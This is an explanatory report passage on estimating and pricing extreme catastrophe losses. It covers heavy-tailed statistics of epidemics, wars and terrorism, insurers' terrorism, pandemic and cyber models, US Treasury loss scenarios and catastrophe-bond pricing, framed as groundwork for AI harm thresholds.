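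Real losses can't be infinite, because the world has a limited amount of money and a limited number of people. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, argue that infinite-mean models are still useful because they often fit the data better. They list published tail indices of 0.6 to 1.5 for earthquake losses, about 0.7 for some windstorm losses, and 0.6 to 0.7 for both nuclear accidents and cyber losses. But *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) cautions that nobody can be certain such a model produced any real dataset. Chen and Wang also point out that the mean-excess plot, one of the usual checks, stops working when the mean is infinite.

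An index of 1 or less is a problem for an insurer that sets prices from average past losses, because one new disaster could multiply the average. It is a smaller problem when choosing a severity threshold, because the probability of exceeding $100 billion is well defined whatever the index.

Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, found a way to obtain a finite average when losses have a known maximum. For deaths, the maximum is the world's population. They replace each death toll y with

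z = L − H × ln((H − y)/(H − L)),

where L is the smallest toll they count and H is the maximum. This barely changes the tolls on record. If H is 7.7 billion, 137.5 million deaths become about 139 million. But 3.85 billion deaths, half the population, become 5.3 billion, and the death of everyone becomes infinity. The new numbers have no upper limit, so Cirillo and Taleb can fit a generalised Pareto distribution to them and then convert the results back to real deaths. They call the resulting average the shadow mean, because it allows for disasters that could happen but are missing from the record.

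### Seventy-two epidemics

Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, applied this method to 72 epidemics that each killed more than 1,000 people, from the Plague of Athens in 429 BC to the first months of COVID-19. The median death toll was 76,000 and the mean was 4.9 million. They set the cut-off at 200,000 deaths, which left 25 epidemics, and estimated ξ at 1.62, or a tail index of about 0.62. For epidemics above the cut-off, the sample mean was 13.9 million deaths and the shadow mean was 20.1 million.

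The standard error of ξ was 0.52, so the tail index could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 1.7. Cirillo and Taleb acknowledge that more data might show that the mean is finite. The estimated index stayed below 1 every time they randomly changed all the death tolls by up to 20% or removed up to seven epidemics.

A plausible reason for such a heavy tail is that epidemics with fairly similar growth rates can have very different death tolls (Taleb, 2020, *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*). An outbreak that starts with 1,000 deaths reaches about 1 million if the toll doubles 10 times, but about 8 million if it doubles 13 times.

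Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, objected that a log-normal distribution, which has a finite mean, fits the same 72 epidemics equally well. When he simulated data from it, the plots looked just like the ones Cirillo and Taleb took as signs of an infinite mean. He could not reject a power law for the 21 largest epidemics, but the log-normal fitted significantly better once he included smaller ones. The power-law exponent also kept rising as he raised the cut-off, instead of levelling off as it should have.

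Corral's objection is a good reason to doubt that the mean is infinite, but it hardly changes the estimated chance of passing a severity threshold. According to Cirillo and Taleb's fitted curve, about 19% of epidemics that kill at least 200,000 people kill at least 10 million. Corral's curve gives 18%. Even at 1 billion deaths, the figures are 1.1% and 0.7%.

The frequency of large epidemics is a bigger source of doubt. Cirillo and Taleb's list has 11 epidemics since 1850 with at least 200,000 deaths, but only 14 in the previous 2,300 years. Many early epidemics are probably missing, and the world's population is now larger. Applying the 19% to the rate since 1850 gives a 1.2% yearly chance of an epidemic that kills 10 million people, compared with 0.2% using the rate over the whole period.

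### Terrorist attacks and wars

Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, asked how surprising the attacks of September 11, 2001 were, given the sizes of other attacks. They used a database of 13,274 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2007, of which 994 killed at least 10 people. The attacks in New York killed 2,749 people by their count, and the next largest attack killed about 500.

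The simplest calculation fits one power law to all the deadly attacks and gives an 18% chance of at least one attack killing 2,749 or more people over the period. That curve predicts too few attacks with 10 or more deaths, so a more accurate version applies a tail index of 1.4 to those attacks only. The chance that one of them kills at least 2,749 people is then (10/2,749)^1.4, or about one in 2,600. Across the 994 attacks with 10 or more deaths, the chance of at least one that large is 1 − exp(−994/2,600), or 32%.

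For their main estimates, they removed September 11 from the data, resampled the remaining attacks 10,000 times and refitted the curve each time. With the cut-off fixed at 10 deaths, the estimated chance was 30%. Letting the method choose a new cut-off each time raised the estimate to 35%, with a 90% interval of 18% to 67%. Two lighter-tailed curves, which the data could not rule out, gave 19% and 11%. For attacks in developed countries alone, the estimate was 3% or 23%, depending on the cut-off.

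Even these wide intervals may be too narrow. Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013), in a published *Discussion* of the paper, tested the method on simulated data. In two of six set-ups, intervals that should have contained the true probability 90% of the time did so only 64% and 71% of the time. Clauset and Woodard (2013), in their *Rejoinder*, defended the power law as a simple curve that is less likely to overfit and has plausible mechanisms. But they agreed that statisticians have no clear way to compare models when changing the cut-off also changes the amount of data.

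Clauset also studied the 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. He estimated a 43% chance per century of a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War, about 16.6 million. Cirillo and Taleb's study of war covers a much longer period and includes civil wars and civilian deaths.

The studies report their exponents differently, so the table converts both to the tail index. Clauset's exponent is the tail index plus one, and Cirillo and Taleb's ξ is the reciprocal of the tail index.

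| Study | Record | Cut-off | Events above it | Reported exponent | Tail index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clauset and Woodard, terrorism | 13,274 attacks, 1968–2007 | 10 deaths | 994 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Clauset, wars between states | 95 wars, 1823–2003 | 7,061 battle deaths | 51 | 1.53 | 0.53 |
| Cirillo and Taleb, armed conflict | 565 conflicts, AD 1–2015 | 25,000 deaths | 331 | 1.50 | 0.67 |
| Cirillo and Taleb, epidemics | 72 epidemics, 429 BC–2020 | 200,000 deaths | 25 | 1.62 | 0.62 |

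Misreading which exponent a paper reports can cause a serious error. Someone who mistook the reported exponent of 2.4 for the tail index of terrorist attacks would underestimate, by a factor of 275, the chance that an attack with at least 10 deaths has at least 2,749.

### Changing conditions

All these estimates assume that the future will resemble the past. White (2013), in another *Discussion* of the terrorism paper, gives the example of assassinations of American presidents. No president had been assassinated by 1864, so a forecaster relying on history would have expected no assassinations over the next 40 years, but there were three. A forecaster in 1902, looking back at those 40 years, would have expected five in the twentieth century, and there was one.

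Modellers can forecast the number of events separately from their sizes. Deadly terrorist attacks rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, largely because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, but the share that killed at least 10 people stayed at about 8%. Clauset and Woodard therefore kept the same curves for attack size and varied the number of attacks. They put the chance of an attack as large as September 11 between 2012 and 2021 at 4–12% with 400 deadly attacks a year, 19–46% with 2,000, and 64–94% with 10,000. The number of attacks affected the result more than the choice of curve.

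This doesn't help if the curve itself changes. *Patterns in conflict dynamics in Yemen and Syria* reports that the fitted exponent fell temporarily in periods with more severe events, which means the tail became heavier. The small number of events makes this uncertain.

A change in the tail could also go unnoticed for decades. Only five wars between states that began from 1940 to 2003 had more than 26,625 battle deaths, compared with 19 that began from 1823 to 1939. When Clauset simulated history with a constant risk of war, 62% of the simulations contained a period at least as peaceful as the one after 1945, so the greater peace that many people see in that period could be due to chance. He estimated that the calm would have to last about another century to be convincing evidence of a change. With so little data, he also can't rule out a moderate change in either direction.

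### Old records and mixed causes

Ancient death tolls are often little better than guesses. Cirillo and Taleb note that the usual figure of 13 million deaths for the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China could be ten times too high. Historians also combine many separate campaigns into one enormous conflict under names such as the Mongol invasions. Cirillo and Taleb could have split any conflict longer than 25 years, but they saw no good reason to choose 25 years rather than 17.

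Instead, they repeatedly removed up to 10% of the conflicts above the cut-off, and the tail index stayed below 1 more than 99% of the time. This is reassuring about random gaps and errors, but less so about errors that all run in the same direction, as they would if chroniclers tended to exaggerate the worst wars.

Combining events with different causes can also mislead. Suppose 95% of disasters above $1 billion have a tail index of 1.5 and the other 5% have a tail index of 0.7. About 0.3% of all these disasters would exceed $100 billion, and two-thirds of those would be of the rarer kind. A statistician who fitted only the common kind would estimate 0.1%.

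Clauset left civil wars out of his study for this reason. In *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) later found that both civil wars and wars between states become very large mainly because the fighting escalates. But very large civil wars tend to calm down, while wars between states can keep escalating, so a single curve for both would be wrong for the largest wars. Mixing also affects the terrorism estimates. When Clauset and Woodard fitted each type of weapon separately, the estimated chance of an attack as large as September 11 rose from 35% to 56%. Chemical and biological weapons accounted for only about 2%, because such attacks had been rare at every size.

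### Outliers from a new mechanism

The largest disasters might come from a process that can't be inferred from smaller ones. September 11 looks like a candidate, since it killed more than five times as many people as the next largest attack in the database. Clauset and Woodard argue that it was not a statistical outlier, because it had an 11–35% chance of happening. They also tested whether their method could recognise a real outlier by adding an event with a one-in-a-thousand chance to simulated data. When the data contained a few hundred events, the method estimated the outlier's probability accurately.

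Their result means that no special mechanism is needed to explain the size of September 11, although there could still have been one. It also doesn't rule out a new mechanism in the future. All 72 epidemics in Cirillo and Taleb's list began naturally, as far as anyone knows. If someone released a pathogen designed to spread quickly and kill most of the people it infected, its death toll would not have to follow a curve fitted to plague, cholera and influenza.

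## How do insurers estimate terrorism, pandemic and cyber disasters?

Insurers estimate losses from terrorism, pandemics and cyber disasters with the same kind of model they use for hurricanes, but they know much less about how often these events happen. An engineer can calculate the damage a truck bomb would do to an office building about as well as the damage a hurricane would do, but nobody has a century of records for working out the yearly chance of such a bombing. Modellers either use expert judgement to estimate the probability, or leave it out and estimate the loss from a single hypothetical event.

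Terrorism, pandemics and cyberattacks are the closest precedents for harm from AI because someone who used an AI system to make a pathogen or malware could cause losses in the same ways. Unlike hurricanes, terrorists and hackers look for weak targets and change their plans when defences improve. Diseases and malware spread from one victim to the next. A cyberattack on a shared supplier can hit thousands of companies in different countries within hours, so an insurer gains little protection from selling policies in many regions.

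There is also little relevant history of terrorist attacks or of cyber incidents that affect many companies at once, according to the US Treasury Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2024).

### Terrorism models

The September 11 attacks cost insurers about $59 billion in 2024 dollars. Modelling companies released their first terrorism models the following year.

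A terrorism modeller starts with a list of possible targets, such as government buildings, stadiums, airports and power stations, and estimates how likely attackers are to choose each one. Experts consider how famous the target is, how many people are usually there and how well guarded it is. Some modellers also use game theory, assuming that attackers want to do as much damage as they can without being stopped. If a city puts barriers around its best-known tower, these models shift some of the risk to other buildings. An insurer's estimated loss on a nearby hotel may then rise, even though the hotel itself has not changed.

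Next, the modeller pairs each target with types of attack, from conventional bombs to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The type of attack can matter more than the target. The Treasury used commercial models to estimate property losses from two attacks on the same nuclear power plant. The Federal Insurance Office reported estimates of $3.9 billion for an aircraft crash and $240.8 billion for sabotage that released radioactive material.

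The damage footprint is the area an attack affects and how badly it affects each part. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program 2026 Data Call* (2026) describes an explosion equal to 10 tons of TNT. It destroys everything within 100 metres, half the value of property between 100 and 300 metres away, and a quarter between 300 and 500 metres. These zones make up 4%, 32% and 64% of the circle, so an insurer whose property is spread evenly across it would lose

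0.04 × 100% + 0.32 × 50% + 0.64 × 25% = 36%

of the value, plus a little more from fire. Insurers have good reason to trust this part of the model for ordinary bombs, because engineers can test explosives and examine bombed buildings. Footprints are less certain for radioactive or biological releases, which depend heavily on the wind.

The last step is to estimate how often attacks happen, usually by asking experts in intelligence and security. Suppose three experts put the yearly chance of a large truck bomb in an American city at one in 50, one in 200 and one in 1,000. Their ordinary average is about one in 115. Their geometric mean, which gives less weight to the highest estimate, is about one in 215. The choice of average therefore changes the estimate by nearly a factor of two.

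Frequency is the weakest part of the model because it depends on people's intentions and on how well the police prevent attacks. Ten years without a large attack could mean that experts overestimated the danger or that the police stopped several plots. New technology can also make an old estimate obsolete. The Geneva Association (2026), an insurance research body, warns that drones and bioengineering are making it easier for violent groups to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials. Clauset and Woodard's estimates of the probability of another attack as large as September 11 within a decade ranged from 4% to 94%, mostly because they varied the number of attacks they assumed.

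Terrorism models are still useful when their attack frequencies are wrong. If every type of attack is twice as common as the model assumes, the yearly probability of each large loss roughly doubles, but the most dangerous addresses stay the same. An insurer can therefore use the model to find places where it covers too much property, even if it doesn't trust the return periods. The Treasury asks for a simple version of this check in its *Instructions for Terrorism Risk Insurance Program (TRIP) 2026 Data Call* (2026). Each insurer reports its largest possible loss from a truck bomb of five to six tons at one address, without having to estimate how likely such an attack is.

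### Pandemic models

Verisk also models pandemics. In a typical pandemic model, each simulated event starts with an invented pathogen. The modeller draws its properties, including how easily it spreads, how long infected people stay contagious and what share of them die, from ranges based on past outbreaks. The model then picks a starting place and simulates the disease spreading through local contact and travel.

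In the simplest version of this calculation, each infected person infects R others at the start, when nobody is immune. If nothing else changes, the share of people who eventually catch the disease is the solution to

share infected = 1 − exp(−R × share infected).

With an R of 1.5, about 58% of people catch the disease. In a city of 10 million where 0.5% of infected people die, about 29,000 people would die. If people avoid each other enough to reduce R to 1.1, only about 18% catch it and 8,800 die. If they reduce R below 1, the outbreak fades. A fairly small difference in behaviour can therefore determine whether an outbreak passes a threshold of 1,000 deaths.

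Modellers therefore have to include the response to a pandemic. They estimate when governments will close schools, how many people will obey, how soon a vaccine will arrive and how many patients hospitals can treat. Laboratory work provides little evidence on these questions, and the answers differ between countries and between pandemics.

*Pandemics: Risks, Impacts, and Mitigation* (Madhav et al., 2017) included an exceedance curve for influenza, published before COVID-19. It put the yearly chance of an influenza pandemic killing nearly 6 million people or more at 1%. COVID-19's reported toll of about 7 million deaths is close to that threshold, while the World Health Organization's estimate of excess deaths is about two and a half times the threshold.

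This was a good estimate of how large a modern pandemic could be, but one pandemic, like one hurricane, is weak evidence about whether the 1% was right. The comparison is also imperfect because the curve covered only influenza, and COVID-19 is caused by a coronavirus. Including coronaviruses and other pathogens would have raised the estimate of total risk.

Deaths were also a poor guide to the financial loss. Much of the cost of COVID-19 came from closed businesses and people staying at home, so a model would have had to predict government policy and public fear to estimate it. A curve for deaths could show how often pandemics pass a threshold of 1,000 deaths, but the $100 billion loss threshold would need another model.

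### Cyber models

Companies that share a supplier can be hit by the same cyber failure, much as buildings on the same stretch of coast can be hit by the same hurricane. A cyber modeller therefore works out which insured companies use each cloud provider, operating system, email service and security product. The event set lists failures of those suppliers, each with a yearly rate, a duration and a share of customers affected. For every affected company, the model estimates lost income, repair costs and ransom payments, then applies the terms of the insurance policy.

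One of those terms is the waiting period, the number of hours a company must be offline before its insurer starts to pay. Guy Carpenter's *Unveiling the Global Impact of CrowdStrike Event* (2024) gives a typical range of 4 to 12 hours. Suppose an outage costs each of 1,000 companies $100,000 an hour, and all of them have policies with an eight-hour wait. If the outage lasts six hours, the economic loss is $600 million and insurers pay nothing. If it lasts 48 hours, the economic loss is $4.8 billion and insurers pay $4 billion, the loss from the last 40 hours.

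The Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) used a commercial cyber model to estimate losses from three attacks. It simulated each attack 10,000 times on artificial sets of policies built from insurers' real data.

| Attack | Insurers covered | Average annual loss | 20-year loss | 1,000-year loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware at an email provider | 23 small insurers | $20.5 million | $51.6 million | $1.7 billion |
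| Mass cancellation of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity | 13 larger insurers | $117.8 million | None | $13.9 billion |
| Ransomware that spreads by itself through an operating system | 61 insurers of all sizes | $238.9 million | None | $49.2 billion |

The table shows how much of the cost comes from rare events, but not which attack is worst, because the sets of insurers differ. The operating-system attack causes no loss at the 50-year return period either, yet it has the highest average annual loss. But someone had to choose the attack rates, and too few attacks of this kind have been seen to check them.

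Guy Carpenter (2025) reports 200-year losses of $20 billion to $46 billion for the global cyber insurance market in 2024, depending on the model. Insurers collected an estimated $16.6 billion in cyber premiums that year, so these losses would equal 1.2 to 2.8 years of premiums. The estimates vary partly because modellers disagree about how to interpret cyber events and how they would unfold.

The models disagree even more about fairly common losses. Advisen's *Cyber Models Put 1:200-Year Loss Event at Up to $33.4B* (2023) describes an earlier comparison of models from CyberCube, Guidewire Cyence and Moody's RMS, using data from 1.8 million policies. Their estimates of the 200-year loss ranged from $15.6 billion to $33.4 billion, a factor of about two, while their estimates of the 50-year loss ranged from $5.5 billion to $24.4 billion, a factor of more than four. For Texas hurricanes, the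 highest of four 50-year estimates was only 39% above the lowest.

Insurance Insider's *Global 1-in-200-year cyber industry loss could hit $46bn* reports that the upper estimate of the 200-year loss rose by 38% between these two comparisons. Some of the rise may reflect growth in the market, since more policies mean larger total claims from the same attack. Policy terms also affect the estimates. Insurance Insider US's *Stringent event wordings could reduce 1-in-100-year US cyber loss by 55%-65%* reports CyberCube's finding that the strictest terms for widespread events could reduce the 100-year loss for American cyber insurers by up to 65%. These terms would leave victims to bear more of the cost without reducing the damage from the attack.

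### Estimates of the CrowdStrike outage

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty software update that accidentally disabled computers around the world. The outage tested how well modellers could estimate losses from the failure of a shared supplier. S&P Global reports that the damage spread beyond CrowdStrike's direct users because many of them were suppliers that other companies depended on.

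Five firms published loss estimates within weeks of the CrowdStrike outage: CyberCube, Guy Carpenter, Guidewire Cyence, the cloud-outage specialist Parametrix and the cyber insurer Coalition. Zywave's *Modelers predict insured losses of $400M to $1.5B for CrowdStrike outage* (2024) collects three of them, and Guy Carpenter's comparison adds the other two.

| Firm | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
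| CyberCube | $400 million to $1.5 billion | Insured loss worldwide, including CrowdStrike's own insurance |
| Guy Carpenter | $300 million to $1 billion | Insured loss |
| Parametrix | $540 million to $1.08 billion | Insured loss of Fortune 500 companies, except Microsoft |
| Coalition | Up to $960 million | Insured loss in the American cyber market |
| Guidewire Cyence | $1 billion to $3 billion | Economic loss |

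The estimates of insured losses overlap, but the lowest and highest differ by a factor of five, even though the event had already happened. The estimates of economic losses agree less well. The Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption* reports that Parametrix estimated $5.4 billion in direct losses for Fortune 500 companies alone, well above Guidewire Cyence's highest figure. The two firms probably counted different things, although Guidewire Cyence's broader count of victims should have produced a higher total.

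CyberCube said the outage could be the largest insured loss in the roughly 20-year history of dedicated cyber insurance, but was far smaller than the extreme events that insurers model. Even at $1.5 billion, it was between a thirtieth and a thirteenth of the 200-year loss. The 2017 malware NotPetya cost insurers more, over $3 billion according to Insurance Business' *The US$50 billion claim keeping insurers awake*, but mostly through policies not written with cyberattacks in mind. Modellers are therefore estimating losses several times larger than any they have seen.

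Comparing these estimates with an AI severity threshold also requires converting insured losses into economic ones. Parametrix estimated that insurers would pay 10–20% of the CrowdStrike losses it counted. At that rate, an insured loss of $20 billion to $46 billion would mean an economic loss of $100 billion to $460 billion, which starts below OpenAI's threshold of "hundreds of billions" and ends within it. But the insured share varies widely. The WannaCry ransomware of 2017 caused an estimated $4 billion in economic losses, of which an estimated $60 million, or 1.5%, was insured. Insurers might pay a larger share of the losses from a long outage, because the waiting period would exclude a smaller part of them.

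### Lloyd's scenarios

Lloyd's of London, a market where many insurers sell cover, has used scenarios for decades to check whether its members could pay for a disaster. In its "realistic disaster scenarios", Lloyd's describes an event in detail and each insurer calculates its own loss. One scenario is a hurricane that strikes Miami and costs insurers more than $100 billion, and another is a two-tonne bomb in Manhattan. Since all the insurers work from the same event, Lloyd's can add up the losses and see whether too many members have insured the same property or rely on the same reinsurers.

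Lloyd's also commissions studies of disasters that would affect whole economies. *Business Blackout* (2015), written with the University of Cambridge, describes a hypothetical cyberattack that damages 50 power generators and leaves 93 million people in the north-eastern United States without electricity. The economic loss is $243 billion in the mildest version and more than $1 trillion in the worst. Lloyd's judged the scenario to be within the 1-in-200-year range that insurers must be able to survive. That gives a rough idea of the scenario's probability, but not of how much less likely the trillion-dollar version is than the mildest one.

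In a later scenario, which Lloyd's and Cambridge published in 2023, a cyberattack on a major financial payments system costs the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years. This figure is an average of three versions of the scenario, weighted by their relative likelihood, with losses from $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion. The chance that any such attack happens in a given year is a separate estimate and much harder to make.

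### The Treasury's data call

The US Treasury runs a larger exercise every year as part of the federal terrorism guarantee, under which the government shares insurers' losses from a very large attack. The Treasury invents an attack and requires insurers to report how much they would lose. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026), who propose a similar exercise for AI, say that 57 firms took part in the Lloyd's scenarios in 2023, while estimates suggest that more than 700 insurers took part in the Treasury's data call in 2017.

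The 2026 scenario is set at 11 a.m. on June 10, 2025, in Ashburn, Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres. Terrorists hijack a fully fuelled cargo jet and blow it up 70 metres above the ground. The explosion damages everything within 500 metres, including eleven data centres and an electrical substation, and kills 40% of the insured workers there. At the same moment, the terrorists use malware they planted earlier to shut down a large cloud provider across the United States. A quarter of its services return after 18 hours, another quarter after 36, another after 72, and the rest after 168.

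The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *2026 Terrorism Risk Insurance Program Data Call* (2026) requires three kinds of insurer to estimate their losses from the attack: larger American insurers, foreign insurers that sell specialised cover in the United States, and "captives", which are owned by the companies they insure. Small insurers are excused from the scenario, and those with less than $10 million in relevant premiums don't have to submit any data. The Treasury published the notice in March and set a deadline of May 15.

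Each insurer finds the policies the attack would affect and works out what it would pay under them. It then divides the loss between itself, its reinsurers and the government, and reports cyber losses separately from property losses and workers' injuries. An outside company combines the answers and removes the insurers' names. Treasury officials publish the totals in a report to Congress every two years.

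The table adds up the totals for the three groups of insurers from the Federal Insurance Office's last two reports.

| Data call | Location of the attack | Projected insured loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Las Vegas | $4.3 billion |
| 2024 | Atlanta | $10.1 billion |
| 2025 | Newark | $1.5 billion |
| 2026 | Ashburn | $14.6 billion |

The attack scenario changes each year, so these figures don't show that terrorism is becoming more expensive. The Atlanta scenario, for example, was a car bomb that spread radioactive caesium across part of the city.

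Nearly nine-tenths of the Ashburn loss comes from the cloud outage. Physical damage and injuries account for about $1.6 billion. This seems low, since Swiss Re's *Insuring AI* (2026) says a single data-centre site can cost $20 billion to build. The buildings in Ashburn may be much cheaper, or their owners may have bought little terrorism insurance.

The cyber total, about $12.9 billion, may be too high as an estimate of insured loss from one attack. The Treasury tells each insurer to choose whichever large cloud provider would cause it the greatest loss. If one insurer chooses Amazon and another chooses Microsoft, the total combines two different disasters. But the total leaves out ransom payments, legal liability, small insurers and everything that policies don't cover, so the economic loss could be far higher.

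*Cloud Down* (2018), an earlier study by Lloyd's and AIR, estimated that losing a leading cloud provider for three to six days would cost the American economy about $15 billion, of which insurers would pay up to $3 billion. The insured loss in the Treasury's scenario is more than four times as large, although the average service is offline for about three days. Companies now rely more on the cloud and buy more cyber insurance, which probably explains much of the difference. The Treasury also chose the worst provider for each insurer, which may explain some of the rest.

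### The $240 billion nuclear attack

Treasury staff used commercial modelling tools to estimate total losses above $240 billion from an attack on nuclear power plants, according to the Federal Insurance Office's 2024 report. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit mention this figure in the middle of their account of the data call, so a reader could easily conclude that insurers had reported it.

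The attack is on one nuclear plant, Indian Point, which is 36 miles north of midtown Manhattan and closed in 2021. The Treasury assumed it was still running, partly to compare the results with government studies from 1957 and 1975. In the scenario, armed attackers disable the safety systems, and the plant releases 15–20% of its radioactive material over several days while the wind blows south towards New York City.

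The $240.8 billion is damage to other people's property. It excludes $5.1 billion in insurance claims for injured workers and the damage to the plant itself. Insurers would pay only a small part of the total, because many property policies exclude nuclear attacks and the special insurance arrangements for nuclear plants provided about $16.1 billion per accident. The $240.8 billion is therefore much closer to an economic loss than to the insured losses in the data call.

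The model estimates only 24 immediate deaths, along with 391,740 injuries among workers, because it assumes that most people in the path of the radiation leave in time. The 1957 study had a worst case of 3,400 deaths. A disaster can therefore exceed OpenAI's higher threshold on financial loss but cause fewer than 50 immediate deaths, and a different assumption about evacuation could put the estimates well above both levels. The Treasury warns that such results "should not be viewed as rigid loss or casualty estimates".

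The exercise shows that terrorism could cause more than $200 billion in damage, but it gives no probability for the attack, so readers can't tell from it whether to expect such losses once in a thousand years or once in a million.

### Scenario losses and modelled probabilities

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, use a standard insurance formula that makes the missing part clear:

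total loss = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N,

where N is the number of disasters in a period and each Z is the loss from one of them. A scenario provides a value of Z for one imagined disaster. A catastrophe model also needs the distribution of N and the full range of values that Z can take.

An insurer reports the same scenario loss however likely the event is, but the likelihood affects how much the event adds to the average annual loss. An attack like the one in Ashburn, with a loss of $14.6 billion, adds $146 million if its yearly chance is one in 100 and $1.46 million if it is one in 10,000.

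Giving the scenario a probability still wouldn't produce a return period for a loss of that size. The chance that terrorists blow up a cargo jet at exactly those coordinates is close to zero, but many other attacks could cost as much. Suppose there are ten, each with a yearly chance of one in 2,000. The chance that at least one happens in a given year is about one in 200, so a loss that large has a return period of about 200 years, compared with 2,000 years for each attack. Any equally costly attack that nobody has thought of would make the return period shorter.

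## How is an extreme loss priced, and when is it left uninsured?

A reinsurer that doesn't trust its estimate of how likely a disaster is still has to set a price or refuse the business. Its premium is the sum of the expected loss, a charge for capital and uncertainty, and expenses. For a loss that happens every few years, the expected loss can be half the premium. For one that happens every few centuries, it may be only a tenth, so a probability inferred from the price can be badly wrong.

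### Pricing a $50 billion layer

The invented event loss table, with its five disasters costing from $1 billion to $1,000 billion, is enough to price a contract. Suppose an insurer facing all those losses wants a reinsurer to pay up to $50 billion of any loss above $150 billion. Reinsurers call such a slice a layer, and the $50 billion is its limit. The three smaller disasters never reach the layer. The $200 billion disaster uses up the whole limit, and so does the $1,000 billion one. Their yearly rates are 0.002 and 0.0005, so the expected loss is

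(0.002 + 0.0005) × $50 billion = $125 million a year, or 0.25% of the limit.

A reinsurer that charged $125 million would break even over many centuries, but it would need $50 billion ready the whole time. Its investors could put that money elsewhere. If they want an extra 2% a year for risking it, on top of the interest from safe investments, the capital charge is $1 billion, or eight times the expected loss. If expenses take 5% of the premium, the premium is

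($125 million + $1,000 million) / 0.95 = $1.18 billion, or about 2.4% of the limit.

The 2% and the 5% are assumptions, but catastrophe bonds provide a check on them. Investors pay the full limit at the start, and a trust keeps it in safe investments. Each year they receive the interest plus a payment from the insurer called the spread. If a large enough disaster happens, the insurer takes some or all of their money. A modelling firm estimates the expected loss, and traders often describe the price as the spread divided by the expected loss, called the multiple.

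According to the trade news service Artemis' *Q2 2026 Catastrophe Bond & ILS Market Report* (2026), bonds issued in the second quarter of 2026 had an average multiple of 2.29. That multiple is the wrong one to use for the layer, because the average bond that quarter had an expected loss of about 2.9% a year, more than ten times the layer's. It would give a price of only $286 million.

A German flood bond issued in June 2026 is a much closer match. It pays the insurer Gothaer up to €100 million of losses above €1.25 billion. Artemis reports an expected loss of 0.19% a year, and the spread is 1.95%, about 10.3 times as much. At that multiple, the layer costs about $1.28 billion a year, of which only $125 million is expected loss. The total is close to the figure calculated from the assumptions.

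An insurer probably couldn't buy the layer even at that price. The world's catastrophe bonds totalled $67.6 billion in late November 2026, according to Artemis' *Catastrophe Bonds, ILS, Reinsurance, Risk Transfer*, and the largest deal in the second quarter raised $1.5 billion.

### Why rarer disasters have higher multiples

The table shows seven bond tranches (separately priced parts of a bond), six of them issued in the second quarter of 2026. Each multiple is the tranche's spread divided by its expected loss.

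| What the tranche covers | Expected loss per year | Spread | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| US storms, Hestia Re Class C | 13.09% | 26% | 2.0 |
| Florida storms, Buttonwood Re Class C | 2.59% | 8% | 3.1 |
| Florida storms, Buttonwood Re Class B | 1.71% | 6.5% | 3.8 |
| Florida storms, Buttonwood Re Class A | 1.10% | 5% | 4.5 |
| Storms in eight US states | 0.57% | 3.5% | 6.1 |
| German floods, Yardstick Re Class A | 0.19% | 1.95% | 10.3 |
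| A year's total Florida storm losses, Buttonwood Re Class D | 0.13% | 6% | 46 |

Between the top row and the German flood bond, the expected loss falls by a factor of 69 but the spread by a factor of only 13. Investors can lose all their money in either case, so they want some return for putting it at risk, however unlikely the disaster is.

Bodoff and Gan (2013), in *An Analysis of the Market Price of Cat Bonds*, found that a straight line fits this pattern well. They studied 115 bonds issued between 1998 and 2008. For American wind, the line was

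spread = 3.33% + 2.40 × expected loss.

They interpret the constant as the return investors require on their capital. It was 3.33% for American wind and 3.78% for Californian earthquakes, but only 1.61% for European wind and 2.28% for Japanese earthquakes. Investors already hold a great deal of Florida and California risk, so they charge more to take on more of it. By these formulas, a bond with an expected loss of 0.25% would pay 3.9% if it covered American wind and 2.2% if it covered European wind, although the modelled risk would be the same.

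The multiplier is harder to explain. For wind, each extra percentage point of modelled expected loss added about 2.4 points to the spread, when it should add about one if investors trusted the model. Bodoff and Gan conjecture that investors charge for the chance that the estimate is too low. That chance matters most for rare events. Suppose the modelled expected loss is 0.13%, and an investor thinks there is a 10% chance that the model has missed something and the true figure is 5%. The investor's own estimate is then 0.9 × 0.13% + 0.1 × 5%, or about 0.6%, nearly five times the model's.

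Doubts of this kind may explain the last row of the table. Artemis' *Mangrove secures upsized $111m of reinsurance from debut Buttonwood Re cat bond* gives the terms but no reason for the price. The Class D tranche covers total losses from all of a year's storms, so several moderate storms could trigger it, and investors may think this is more likely than the model implies.

### Reading a probability from a price

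Dividing the 6% spread on that tranche by the average multiple of 2.29 gives an implied expected loss of 2.6%, which is 20 times the modelled figure. Using the right multiple for a rare event would give a better estimate, but choosing that multiple requires knowing how rare the event is.

Prices can also change when the hazard has not. The average multiple for second-quarter bonds fell from 4.82 in 2023 to 2.29 in 2026, so anyone who assumed a constant multiple would conclude that the hazard had halved. Insurance Journal's *Catastrophe-Bond Risk Premia Drop to Rates Last Seen in 2022* (2026) attributes lower returns in 2025 to a lack of major losses, which let the insurers selling the bonds offer investors less. Lane's *Good News, Bad News and Old News* (2026) reports that yields on outstanding bonds rose from 5.14% to 5.98% in a single quarter, while their expected loss rose only from 2.39%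 to 2.45%. By October, spreads had fallen to their lowest since 2017 (Evans, 2026, *Cat bond risk spreads fall to lowest level since 2017*).

These swings follow a loose cycle. Lane and Beckwith (2025), in *ILS Total Returns 2026?*, count about four years of low prices in 2002–2005 and again in 2013–2017, and find that high prices usually last two or three years. They see no particular reason for the timing.

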